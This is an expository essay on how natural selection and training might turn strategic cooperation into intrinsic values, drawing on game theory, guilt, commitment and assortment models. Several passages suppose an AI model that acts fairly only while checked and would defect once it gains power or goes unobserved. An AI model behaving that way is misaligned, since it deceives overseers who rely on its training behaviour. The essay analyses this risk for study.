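# How selection can turn instrumental cooperation into intrinsic values, and whether it would do so in AI

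## How a strategy could become a value

In evolutionary biology, cooperation means that one individual suffers a loss so that another benefits. Natural selection favours traits that help individuals leave more descendants, so biologists have had to explain why such help survives. They have found several reasons. The recipient may be a relative who carries the same genes, or may return the favour later. Others may also learn of the help and treat the helper better for it. Each of these can make cooperation beneficial on average, even when a single act is a loss.

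People seem to cooperate even when they gain nothing from it. They give to charities that will never repay them and keep promises that nobody could enforce, and many say they do so because they care about the other person or about fairness. A common explanation is that selection for useful cooperation produced minds that value cooperation for its own sake. Some arguments about artificial intelligence extend this explanation. If living among others made humans care about one another, then perhaps AI systems that develop among other agents will come to care as well. Whether that follows depends on how humans came to value cooperation, which rests on some simple arithmetic.

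### When cooperation pays

The usual model is the donation game, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b, while a player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Both b and c are measured in material payoff, meaning the quantity that determines selection, such as number of offspring. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0 each. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. In a large population whose members meet at random and only once, defectors always get more than cooperators, so selection eliminates the cooperators, even though a population made up only of cooperators would have the highest average payoff.

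Repetition changes the sums. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, which gives them 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose too that they play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move. Two such players cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat collects b once and nothing after that. Reciprocity holds its ground when

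(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At w = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and each reciprocator earns 20, while a constant defector would have earned 3. At w = 0.2, the reciprocators earn only 2.5, so defecting is better. The same threshold applies to a single lapse. A player who defects once and then resumes cooperating saves 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so the player gains from the lapse only when w is below one third. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1992) described this condition in *Citation Classic Commentary*, writing that reciprocity can be stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough".

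The condition concerns whether reciprocity can last once it is common. A few reciprocators among defectors lose 1 to every defector they meet, and at w = 0.9 they come out ahead only when they make up more than one in eighteen of the population. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of retaliation, so more forgiving strategies do better where errors are frequent. Among reciprocators, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as everyone else, so selection does not stop them from becoming common, and defectors can then exploit them. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes cooperation and defection alternating over evolutionary time.

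In this model, an agent that didn't care about its partner could still work out the threshold and cooperate whenever w was high enough. It could also defect when the partner was unlikely to find out, which a caring agent would not do. Let p be the chance that the partner finds out about a defection. Defecting still saves 1, but the expected loss is now only 3 × w × p. With w = 0.9 and p = 0.2, that loss is 0.54, so the calculating agent defects and comes out 0.46 ahead on average. Each time the defection goes unnoticed, it keeps the whole of c. The caring agent cooperates and forgoes the gain. Over many such occasions, the calculating agent should leave more descendants. Why would selection favor agents that care?

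For selection to favour caring, caring must bring some other gain that makes up for the lost c. Perhaps calculation is slow and often wrong, so an agent who never weighs the odds avoids some serious misjudgements. Or perhaps agents seek out partners whose concern they can see, which is close to how the biologist Robert Trivers explained the role of gratitude and guilt in reciprocity. In either case, an agent who cares would do worse on some occasions but better over a lifetime. This would still be caring rather than disguised calculation, because the lifetime gain need not be one of the agent's reasons.

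### What selection favours and what the agent wants

That last point rests on the distinction between ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, and proximate explanations, which concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). The ultimate explanation of parental care is that parents who fed and protected their young left more surviving descendants than parents who did not. The proximate explanation is that parents love their children, which leads them to provide care whether or not they have any view about descendants. A parent who learns that a child will never have children does not usually love it less, even though the reproductive benefit that explains the love has disappeared.

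The word "altruism" is used at both levels, which causes much confusion. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's. Psychological altruism is a desire for someone else's welfare for its own sake, whatever its effect on reproduction. Parental love is normally altruism only in the psychological sense, since caring for one's young raises one's reproductive success. A sterile worker ant that dies defending its nest is an altruist in the evolutionary sense, but it may have no desires at all. Social scientists have added further meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* takes one from a literature review by Clavien and Chapuisat, in which an act is altruistic if it comes from a preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself. That preference may still be a means to something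 else, such as the agent's own pleasure or wealth.

Researchers have argued over this boundary in the case of strong reciprocity, which is people's tendency to cooperate, and to punish those who don't, even when they will probably never recover what they give up. Some advocates offer it as an explanation of human cooperation. Critics reply that it is a proximate mechanism mistaken for an ultimate explanation. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (2017) presents both positions. The criticism has some force whatever one thinks of strong reciprocity. It may be true that people cooperate because they value fairness, but that doesn't explain why selection didn't replace them with people who only acted fairly when watched.

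Cooperation is instrumental when an agent cooperates because it expects to get something else it wants. An intrinsic value, which philosophers also call a terminal value or an ultimate desire, is something the agent wants for its own sake. Despite its name, an ultimate desire belongs to the proximate explanation of behaviour. Internalization is the process by which behaviour that was useful, or that others enforced, becomes valued for its own sake. Natural selection could do this over many generations by favouring minds that care from the start, and learning could do so within a single life.

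### Telling a value from a strategy

An agent that cooperates only for the benefits behaves the same as one that values cooperation for its own sake, as long as cooperation is beneficial. The working test of an intrinsic value is therefore whether the agent keeps cooperating when it knows it will no longer benefit.

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades on experiments of this form. In one from 1986, he and his colleagues gave students confidential notes from "Janet", a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and later offered them a chance to spend time with her. The experimenters raised or lowered empathy by asking some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read her notes objectively. Some students knew that both the experimenter and Janet would learn of a refusal. Others returned their answers in sealed envelopes and were assured that, if they declined, Janet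 would never learn they had been asked. If empathetic people help only because they fear that others will think badly of them, empathy should make no difference when refusals are secret. But the students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more of their time whether or not anyone would know.

Secrecy removes only one kind of payoff. Helping might also relieve the helper's own distress at seeing someone suffer, so Batson's group ran further experiments in which subjects watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receiving electric shocks, and could volunteer to take her place. Subjects who believed that Elaine shared their values tended to volunteer even when they could leave. However, when the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, even subjects who felt considerable empathy helped less if leaving was easy. A person may value another's welfare for its own sake but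 value avoiding pain more, so refusing to help when it would hurt a lot does not show that the person lacks the first value.

The word "knows" also raises a difficulty. An experimenter can hide a choice from every human being, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a subject who believes in an all-seeing God may still expect punishment for refusing. The payoff that matters is the one the agent believes in, and nobody can be sure of having removed all of it. The entry concludes from Batson's programme that genuine altruism remains a serious possibility but has not been established, which seems right. A registered replication in 2018 with 680 participants strongly supported the link between empathy and helping, which was not in dispute.

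The test's more serious weakness is that behavior can also persist out of habit or error. Gęsiarz and Crockett, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argue that some helping comes from a system that repeats whatever brought rewards in the past, even when the reward is missing. Someone who helps in this way passes the test without valuing helping for its own sake. An agent may also carry on because it has misunderstood the situation or does not believe what it has been told about it.

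Time helps to separate these cases. In the discussion beneath *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, one commenter distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from working out each time that friendly behaviour is useful, and from having worked it out long ago and carried on without thinking. The commenter considers the unthinking routine fragile. A person may walk the same way for decades without thinking about it, but will change gait at once in high heels. On this view, a cooperative habit would soon fade once the agent noticed that it no longer served any purpose, whereas an intrinsic value needs no further purpose. The contrast is probably too sharp for humans, who keep plenty of useless habits, but it suggests a stricter form of the test, in which the agent is told that the payoff is gone, also learns this from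 repeated experience, and is observed after it has had time to reconsider.

A second check is to vary the benefit to the other party. If the usual way of helping a friend stops doing the friend any good, someone who values the friend's welfare will look for another way to help, while someone acting from habit will keep doing the same thing. This check also gives some evidence of what the agent values. A person who helps in secret because a rule requires it intrinsically values keeping the rule, and may not particularly care about the person who benefits.

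### From human evolution to AI

With these terms in place, the argument about AI can take the form of four premises:

1. Cooperation pays among agents that deal with one another repeatedly.
2. Selection for such cooperation tends to produce agents that value it intrinsically.
3. Similar pressures will shape AI systems.
4. The resulting value survives when the agent gains power and comes to understand itself.

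According to what this report calls the convergence argument, minds shaped among other agents tend to end up with cooperative values, whatever goals they started with. Its supporters seldom set it out in this form. Millidge defends a version in which competition among many AI systems of roughly equal power shapes their values. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes the view in *Niceness is unnatural* but rejects it, arguing that minds can get the benefits of kindness without being kind. As he describes the view, a young mind may have few ways to grow up successfully among others who reward it for playing nicely and penalise it for crossing them, and one of the common ways may be to make kindness a core goal. He reports that supporters also argue that if caring about others were only a handicap, one would expect sociopathy to have taken over the human population, which it has not.

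The repeated donation game supports the first premise, within the limits already described, but not the second, because an agent that merely computes w and p satisfies every equation in the model. The sociopathy evidence bears on the second premise, but it comes from one species and shows only that caring can compete successfully there. The last premise matters because power weakens the original reason to cooperate. An agent whose cooperation was instrumental will stop cooperating once it no longer needs its partners or can defect without fear of retaliation, because it is then in the position of a player for whom w has fallen to zero.

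In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. According to the convergence argument, highly intelligent minds with no concern for others could exist, as the thesis implies, but training among other agents would seldom produce them.

Bostrom allows that aliens from an intelligent social species might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about their reputation, because they, like humans, would have evolved. He thinks an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about any of these things, even slightly. Supporters of the convergence argument can accept both claims. They disagree with him about which case a trained AI system will resemble, and that depends on the training.

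Developers make most current AI systems by gradient training. A model contains very many adjustable numbers, which together determine its output. The training procedure runs the model on an example, scores the output against an objective, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number would improve the score. It then shifts all the numbers a little in the better direction and repeats the process a very large number of times. For a language model, the first objective is usually to predict the next piece of a text, and later objectives may reward completed tasks or answers that graders prefer.

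Gradient training, like natural selection, acts on behavior regardless of the motive behind it, so the puzzle about caring returns in full. Suppose two versions of a model deal fairly with their partners in every training episode, one because it values fair dealing and the other because it predicts that fair dealing will score well. Both earn the same score, and they would behave differently only in some later exchange where cheating was advantageous and nobody was checking.

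## Moral emotions as visible commitments

A partner who could tell those two versions of the model apart would deal only with the one that valued fairness. People cannot read one another's motives directly either, but they can see a blush or hear a voice shake. If they choose partners by these signs, a caring person may gain enough from the partners she attracts to make up for what she loses by not cheating.

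### The emotions that regulate exchange

Trivers (1971) argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* that selection had shaped several human emotions to regulate the exchange of favours. Sympathy prompts people to help, and because it grows with the other person's need, it directs help to where a small sacrifice brings a large benefit. Gratitude prompts the recipient to return the favour, and people feel more of it when the favour required a large sacrifice from the giver or did them a lot of good. Moral anger, which Trivers called moralistic aggression, protects a helper who would otherwise keep giving to someone who never gives back. An angry helper may also punish the cheat or break off the relationship, which gives the cheat a reason to reform. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends and behave better afterwards, so that the relationship survives.

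The repeated donation game illustrates how valuable guilt can be. At w = 0.9, the future rounds of a cooperative relationship are worth 18 to each player on average. Someone who has saved 1 by cheating, and whose partner is about to leave for good, would benefit from giving up several units to make an apology that the partner accepts. Vaish (2018) reviews evidence that guilt leads children as young as two or three to repair harm they have done, though they are probably not estimating the value of future rounds. Signs of guilt also calm victims and bystanders and make them more willing to cooperate with the offender.

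Someone who calculated well enough could do all this without feeling anything, but Trivers suggested that people would also judge each other's motives. They would distrust someone who helped without the usual feelings, since that person might stop helping when circumstances changed. He therefore expected selection to also favour sham guilt and sham gratitude, and then to favour people who could see through them.

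### Giving up the option to cheat

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a merchant who signs a contract that lets the law punish him if he fails to repay a loan. The lender trusts him because he would now be worse off if he cheated. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), proposed that emotions can serve the same purpose as such a contract. On their theory, guilt and anger are commitment devices, which make a person's promises or threats credible by binding her to act against her later interest.

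Suppose a job involves handling cash without supervision. Once hired, an employee would be materially better off without a conscience. But an employer who can recognise a conscience will not hire anyone who lacks one, so the honest applicant earns a wage and the dishonest applicant gets neither the wage nor the cash. The conscience benefits its owner only if it prevents theft and the employer can detect it in advance. If nobody can detect it, it only costs her the money she does not steal. This may be one reason why people have emotions they cannot control, since guilt that people could switch off whenever it became inconvenient would not reassure an employer. *How the Mind Works* (Pinker, 1997) seeks a Darwinian explanation for such emotions.

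Experiments give the theory partial support. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which they filmed pairs of players talking before a prisoner's dilemma. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners did not clearly respond to the smiles. Other experimenters have found that partners do respond. Smiles that lacked the eye-muscle movement of a felt smile also predicted cooperation, which is some evidence against the idea that only hard-to-fake signals are informative.

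In another of their experiments, a proposer offered to split a dollar and a responder could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Before the offer, the responder sent a demand with a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. Anger made no difference when she demanded 50%, which was believable anyway. This supports the claim that anger makes threats credible. But the responder was an actress who could look angry on request, so the experiment also shows that a skilled performer can get the benefit of anger without being committed to anything.

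### A trust game with guilt

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach to modelling such cases. Each agent inherits preferences, which may differ from its material payoff, rather than a strategy as in the simplest evolutionary models. The modeller works out what agents with those preferences will do when they meet, given what they know about each other, and then counts the material payoffs. Preferences whose owners got more become more common, and the calculation is repeated with the new population. A preference affects its owner's payoff directly by changing what the owner does. As *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains, it also has an indirect effect when others can observe it, because they react to it. Guilt directly lowers its owner's payoff, so when partners meet at random it can spread only if the indirect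 effect outweighs that loss.

In a game between a truster and a trustee, both get 1 if the truster refuses to deal. If she trusts him and he honours the trust, both get 2. If he betrays her, he gets 3 and she gets 0. A trustee who cares only about his material payoff will betray her, and a truster who expects this will refuse, so both get 1 when they could have had 2. If some trustees feel guilt that makes betrayal as unpleasant to them as losing m units, they will honour trust when 3 − m is less than 2, that is, when m is greater than 1. The share of trustees who are guilt-prone in this sense is g.

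If trusters can see which trustees are guilt-prone, they deal only with those. Guilt-prone trustees then get 2 and guiltless ones get 1, so guilt spreads. If trusters can't tell, they have to treat all trustees alike. Trusting gives a truster 2g on average, where g is the share of trustees who are guilt-prone, and refusing gives her 1, so she trusts as long as g is above one half. While she does, guilt-prone trustees get 2 and guiltless ones get 3, so guilt declines. Once g falls to one half, trust stops, every trustee gets 1, and selection no longer acts on guilt. If a few trusters still trust by mistake, guiltless trustees gain more from the mistakes than guilt-prone ones do, and guilt keeps declining.

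Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. Suppose a truster can pay k, which is less than one half, to learn a trustee's type. Her average payoffs are then:

- 1 if she refuses
- 2g if she trusts without inspecting
- 2g + (1 − g) − k, or 1 + g − k, if she inspects and trusts only the guilt-prone.

Trusters do better by inspecting than by refusing when g is above k, and better than by trusting blindly when g is below 1 − k. Between those two values they inspect, so guilt-prone trustees get 2, guiltless ones get 1, and guilt spreads. Above 1 − k, cheats are too rare to be worth looking for, so trusters trust everyone, the guiltless get 3, and guilt declines. The guilt-prone share therefore settles at 1 − k from any starting share above k. Below k, inspecting and trusting blindly both give trusters less than refusing does, so nobody trusts and guilt has no advantage.

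With k = 0.2, guilt-prone trustees end up as 80% of all trustees. Half the trusters inspect at that point, because this gives a guiltless trustee an equal chance of getting 1 or 3, which averages to the 2 that a guilt-prone trustee gets. One encounter in ten ends in betrayal. A population that starts with only 15% guilt-prone trustees never begins to trust. Frank also expected honest and dishonest people to coexist because checking takes effort. Trust in this sense means inspecting less, and *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models it similarly, as reduced monitoring of a partner.

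The share settles only because trusters can decide anew whether inspection is worthwhile. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) found in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* that when players' access to information evolves rather than being chosen, the population in a related trust game circles the resting point without reaching it.

Selection in this game also favours guilt only up to the level needed to resist the temptation. A trustee with m = 1.5 does as well as one with m = 10, since both honour trust when betrayal would gain them 1 extra. If betrayal gained them 2 extra, only the second would still honour trust. A person can value honesty for its own sake and still give it up when the stakes are higher than any that shaped the value. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the convergence argument, because an agent that gains power will probably face larger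 temptations than it did before.

### When signals can be faked

So far, inspection has always revealed the truth. But a guiltless trustee who could pass for guilt-prone would get 3 instead of 1. The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection to the indirect evolutionary approach in 2001. People can fake threats as well as promises. Collins, in *Emotions*, quotes Richard Nixon on his "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was capable of anything, and he did not have to be mad for that to work. Even signals that take little effort can be effective. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, note that anonymous strangers who have broken trust often win it back with promises and apologies.

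The "secret handshake", which the economist Arthur Robson described in 1990, shows how a signal can start cooperation and how mimics can then end it. Suppose a few mutants appear in a population that always defects in the donation game. They give a signal that the others ignore, cooperate with anyone who gives it, and defect against everyone else. They get 0 against the others, as everyone does, and 2 among themselves, so they spread. But a later mutant can give the signal and then defect. It gets 3 from each honest signaller, while honest signallers get only 2 from each other, so mimics spread until the signal no longer predicts cooperation.

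Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) modeled how preferences evolve when any preference can arise by mutation and each player observes the opponent's true preferences with probability p. When p is at or near 1, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which in the donation game means mutual cooperation. When p is zero, only an equilibrium of the material game can be stable, which in the donation game means mutual defection. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the model to players from separate populations.

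Even a small p can destabilise mutual defection. Mutants who cooperate only when they recognise each other get 2p on average when they meet, and lose nothing against anyone else. Tu and Juang give a prisoner's dilemma in which this happens at every p above zero. But players in these models see either the truth or nothing, so nobody can deceive anyone. Tu and Juang report that when Pardo (2017) added a chance of observing false preferences, enough noise made every strict equilibrium stable again, including mutual defection. In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by changing strategy alone.

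Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each individual in their model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. A more sophisticated player has some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated one. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver intends to do. When neither player is deceived, both see each other's preferences. They find that an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This is the fitness lost to extra sophistication divided by the chance that it deceives an opponent at the lowest level, calculated for the level that gives the smallest ratio.

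In the donation game, defecting against a cooperator gains 1. Suppose there is only one higher level of sophistication, and reaching it costs 0.6. If players at that level deceive less sophisticated opponents half the time, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation can last. If they succeed four times in five, the effective cost falls to 0.75 and cooperation breaks down. The model makes cooperation easier to sustain by assuming that players of equal sophistication always see each other's true preferences. It also assumes that anyone good at deceiving is equally good at detecting deception, which Heller and Mohlin acknowledge is a simplification.

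### Altruism in a single encounter

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) apply the indirect approach to a general concern for others, rather than to a more specific emotion such as guilt or anger. Each agent gives weight δ to its partner's payoff and 1 − δ to its own, with δ between 0 and 1. Agents play an equilibrium of the game defined by these weighted payoffs, but reproduce according to their material payoffs. They play each game once, so cooperating can't earn a return in a later round. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two defectors get 1 each, and two cooperators get R each, which Salahshour and Couzin vary.

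When R = 4.5, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperating at 4.5 and defecting at 5(1 − δ), so it cooperates if δ is above 0.1. An agent facing a defector values cooperating at 5δ and defecting at 1, so it cooperates only if δ is above 0.2. Agents with δ below 0.1 therefore always defect, and agents above 0.2 always cooperate. Those in between are conditional cooperators, who cooperate only with partners who will too. They make altruism advantageous because they defect against anyone who cares too little.

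When the simulations start with entirely selfish agents, cooperation evolves if R is above 4, but the population keeps cycling. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators do better and increase. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, until conditional cooperators recover by refusing to cooperate with defectors. If R is below 4, no agent can be a conditional cooperator, and defectors take over.

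The donation game lies exactly on that boundary. The two thresholds coincide for any b and c (both are one quarter when b = 3 and c = 1), so every agent either always cooperates or always defects, and the defectors win. Sustaining cooperation there would take a preference that depends on what the partner is like, as gratitude and anger do, rather than a fixed weight on the partner's payoff.

The result also requires every agent to know its partner's δ exactly, so no agent can pretend to care more than it does. Salahshour and Couzin think exact knowledge may be a reasonable assumption in small groups or where people have reputations, and they accept that uncertainty could change the outcome. The model gives good reason to think altruism can evolve without repeated interactions once others can see it, but it does not explain how altruism would become visible.

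### Checking partners and refusing them

In the trust game, a guiltless trustee who passes inspection gets 3 and a guilt-prone one gets 2. Faking guilt must therefore reduce the trustee's payoff by more than 1 per encounter to stop fakes from spreading. If partners see only past conduct, a calculating trustee can keep a clean record until a betrayal would gain more than the record is worth. Selection based on records therefore favours trustees who are honest for strategic reasons as much as those who value honesty itself. Güth and Kliemt (2004) compared eBay with a model of trust among strangers and concluded that the site relied more on community feeling and intrinsic motivation than on reputation scores.

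Visible guilt would bring no advantage if trusters could not refuse to deal, because a guiltless trustee would get 3 from everyone even if his type were obvious. Guilt brings a larger advantage if trusters can also look elsewhere. If a truster can dismiss guiltless trustees and keep inspecting others until she finds a guilt-prone one, she pays k/g on average to get 2. She does this as long as 2 − k/g is more than the 2g she would get from blind trust. With k = 0.2, the guilt-prone share settles at about 89% instead of 80%. A landlord or ruler therefore has much less to gain from visible guilt when his partners have nowhere else to go.

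Even with reliable signals and free choice, the mechanism does not favour kindness in particular. Heller and Mohlin point out that economists have used the same approach to explain spite, because a visible willingness to harm others can also change how they behave. A truster also does not need her partner to feel guilt, because a deposit that he would forfeit by cheating protects her just as well. AI systems may have other ways to earn trust without caring about anyone. Guilt has an advantage only where such guarantees are unavailable or more burdensome.

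## Hidden preferences and the tendency of like to meet like

In the trust game, guilt became less common whenever trusters could not see who felt it. That calculation assumed that guilt-prone and guiltless people meet the same mix of partners. The assumption fails in a family, where someone who has inherited a trait is unusually likely to deal with others who have it. A cooperative person then receives more cooperation than a selfish one, even if nobody can see anyone's motives.

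Assortment, written σ, measures how strongly like tends to meet like. When a type is very rare, σ is the chance that one of its members meets another. At σ = 0 partners meet at random, and at σ = 1 everyone meets only their own type.

### Acting as one would have everyone act

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, used the indirect evolutionary approach to work out which preferences survive when partners cannot see them. The agents in their model know how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it, but not which type they are facing. Almost any preference can arise by mutation, including altruism, self-interest and a dislike of inequality. The family of preferences that does best has the form

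u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here x is what the agent does, y is what its partner does, and u is what the agent tries to maximise. The agent's material payoff is π(x, y), so π(x, x) is what it would get if its partner also did x. The weight κ, which Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. An agent with κ = 0 is purely self-interested. An agent with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule and does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

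In the donation game, cooperating costs the agent c in the actual encounter, whatever the partner does. In the imagined encounter, where both act alike, cooperating brings b − c and defecting brings nothing. The agent therefore cooperates when

κ(b − c) − (1 − κ)c > 0, which simplifies to κ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, it cooperates when κ is above one third.

The theorem is that the stable κ equals σ. Suppose nearly everyone does x and a rare mutant does z. The mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it gets (1 − σ)π(z, x) + σπ(z, z) on average. Residents with κ = σ maximise this same quantity when they choose x. If x is their only best choice, any mutant that acts differently gets less than they do. If residents do anything else, some mutant with a better reply can spread.

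Only the mutant's behaviour matters here, so the theorem cannot distinguish between preferences that lead to the same acts. At σ = 0.5, agents with κ = 0.4 and κ = 0.9 both always cooperate in the donation game and do equally well. At σ = 0.2, self-interested agents are safe because agents with κ = 0.2 would defect too. Other games distinguish between more of these preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma from Alger and Weibull, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2. Agents with κ up to one quarter always defect, and those with κ of two thirds or more always cooperate. Agents in between randomise, and at κ = 0.5 they cooperate two thirds of the time.

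This offers one explanation of why selection would favour agents that care. A moral agent gains nothing from its own cooperation, because its partner cannot foresee it and the two never meet again. But its partners are often moral too, and what they give can make up for the c it loses. The weight κ also does not depend on the stakes. Selection in the trust game favoured only enough guilt to resist the usual temptation, whereas an agent with κ = 0.5 still cooperates when b and c are both a thousand times larger. It stops cooperating only when c is more than half of b.

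### Hamilton's rule and correlated strategies

Biologists have known the arithmetic since 1964, when William Hamilton published the rule that selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c.

Here r is relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one quarter for half-siblings. If b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling, because rb is 1.5 and exceeds c, but not a half-sibling, for whom rb is only 0.75. Putting κ = σ = r into the condition for moral agents to cooperate gives the same inequality. Hamilton's rule identifies the acts that selection favours, and Alger and Weibull's theorem describes a preference that would lead an agent to choose them.

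Kinship is only one way of bringing cooperators together. The philosopher Brian Skyrms emphasised in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that cooperation can spread in a single-round prisoner's dilemma whenever strategies are sufficiently correlated. If σ stays the same however common cooperators are, a cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator is always σ higher than a defector's. A cooperator therefore receives σb more on average but gives up c. At σ = 0.4, cooperators come out 0.2 ahead and take over.

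Skyrms also connected correlation with a dispute in decision theory about whether people should treat their own choices as evidence. An agent in this population that wanted only its own payoff could still cooperate if it reasoned that its partner would probably choose as it did. So even here, cooperation that no partner can reward does not prove that an agent values cooperation intrinsically.

With random matching, σ is zero and, according to the theorem, selection favours pure self-interest. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) interprets the result the same way. Repeated meetings do not change this. Self-interested players can sustain cooperation through reciprocity, but if chance decides who is paired with whom, σ is still zero and κ brings no advantage. The theorem does not guarantee that self-interest is stable in a repeated game, because several strategies are often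 equally good replies, but it gives no reason to expect morality either. In a village, the same people meet repeatedly and also tend to share relatives and teachers, so it is easy to mistake the effects of assortment for those of repetition.

### Where assortment comes from

Suppose each child takes its values from one parent or the other with equal probability. If a child has a rare value, almost certainly only one of its parents has it, and a sibling has a one in two chance of taking it from that parent. Assortment between siblings is therefore one half, whether children acquire the value through genes or through upbringing.

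Groups can produce assortment among unrelated people. New values often begin in one place and spread by teaching or imitation, and people mostly deal with those who live near them or resemble them. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who form partnerships after graduating. A teacher in one class of 100 changes the ethics course and influences 40 students. If half of all partnerships are between classmates, the probability that an influenced student's partner was also influenced is 39/99 × 1/2, or about 0.2. This is too low to favour cooperation in the donation game, where the teacher would have to influence more than 67 of the 100 students.

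The prediction changes if each partner can see which class the other came from, but still not the other's values. Assortment is then 39/99, or about 0.39, among classmates and zero between classes. Selection favours people who cooperate with classmates and are entirely self-interested with everyone else. In the same way, a person could be moral at home and selfish in a market. The model predicts that people here will be indifferent to outsiders, but they have no reason to harm them.

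Limited dispersal, in which offspring settle near their parents, also surrounds cooperators with other cooperators, but this may not help them. Cooperative neighbours raise more offspring, but if those offspring stay nearby, they compete for space mainly with the offspring of other cooperators. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, point out that the two effects cancel if individuals meet their own type as often in competition as in cooperation. Recognising kin avoids the problem, because an animal can help its siblings and compete with everyone.

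Agents can also create assortment by choosing their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), agents can leave their partners for others, and in every stable outcome they pair only with agents who carry the same visible label. Agents who prefer their own kind and play efficiently with them prevail even when nobody can see preferences directly. If others can observe who changes partners and what happens next, they can infer something about motives, which restores some of the visibility that Alger and Weibull's model leaves out.

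Humans do not fit that model very well. Akdeniz and colleagues note that ancestral human groups seem to have been no more genetically distinct from one another than those of other primates, and that people behave morally towards unrelated strangers. Humans are also unusually good at working out what others want, so hidden preferences are an unlikely origin for a distinctively human morality. Culture may be part of the answer, since human groups differ more in culture than in genes. Even so, the theorem explains concern for siblings much better than it explains anonymous gifts to charity.

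### A counterexample and a rival

The theorem also has a technical gap. Akdeniz and colleagues constructed a game in which two partners put effort into a shared project and the larger effort counts for more. At σ = 0.5, moral agents with κ = 0.5 each put in 1.5 and get a payoff of 3.75. A mutant that likes 1.45 and 1.55 equally, and picks between them at random, gets about 3.7512. Uneven efforts produce slightly more on average, which more than offsets the slightly larger deduction for effort. The mutant can therefore invade a population that should be stable according to the theorem.

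Admitting only mutants whose utility is concave fixes the problem, because it rules out an agent with two separate favourite efforts. Akdeniz and colleagues considered the failure relatively minor. In their follow-up, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023), they accept that the theorem holds but object to its definition of stability. A type counts as stable if it does better than rare mutants in every equilibrium where all agents of the same type choose the same strategy. When no such equilibrium exists, as in some games where agents can't randomise, the type automatically counts as stable.

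When Akdeniz and colleagues allowed more equilibria, a different preference, regular altruism, did better. A regular altruist maximises its own payoff plus α times its partner's actual payoff, or π(x, y) + απ(y, x). In the donation game it cooperates when α is above c/b, just as a moral agent cooperates when κ is above c/b. Salahshour and Couzin's threshold for the same game was one quarter because they made the weights on an agent's own payoff and its partner's add up to one.

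The two preferences come apart when only the larger effort counts. Suppose that both partners get four times the larger effort, and each loses the square of their own. A coin toss decides which partner works harder. With σ, κ and α all at 0.5, the results are:

| Population | Larger effort | Smaller effort | Residents' average payoff | Rare mutant's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agents | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 (altruist) |
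| Altruists | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 6.5 (moral agent) |

Altruists can invade moral agents, but not the reverse. The smaller effort of 1 is wasted because the project already has the larger effort of 2. A moral agent still makes the smaller effort because it would matter if the partner did the same. An altruist doesn't, because it would help nobody.

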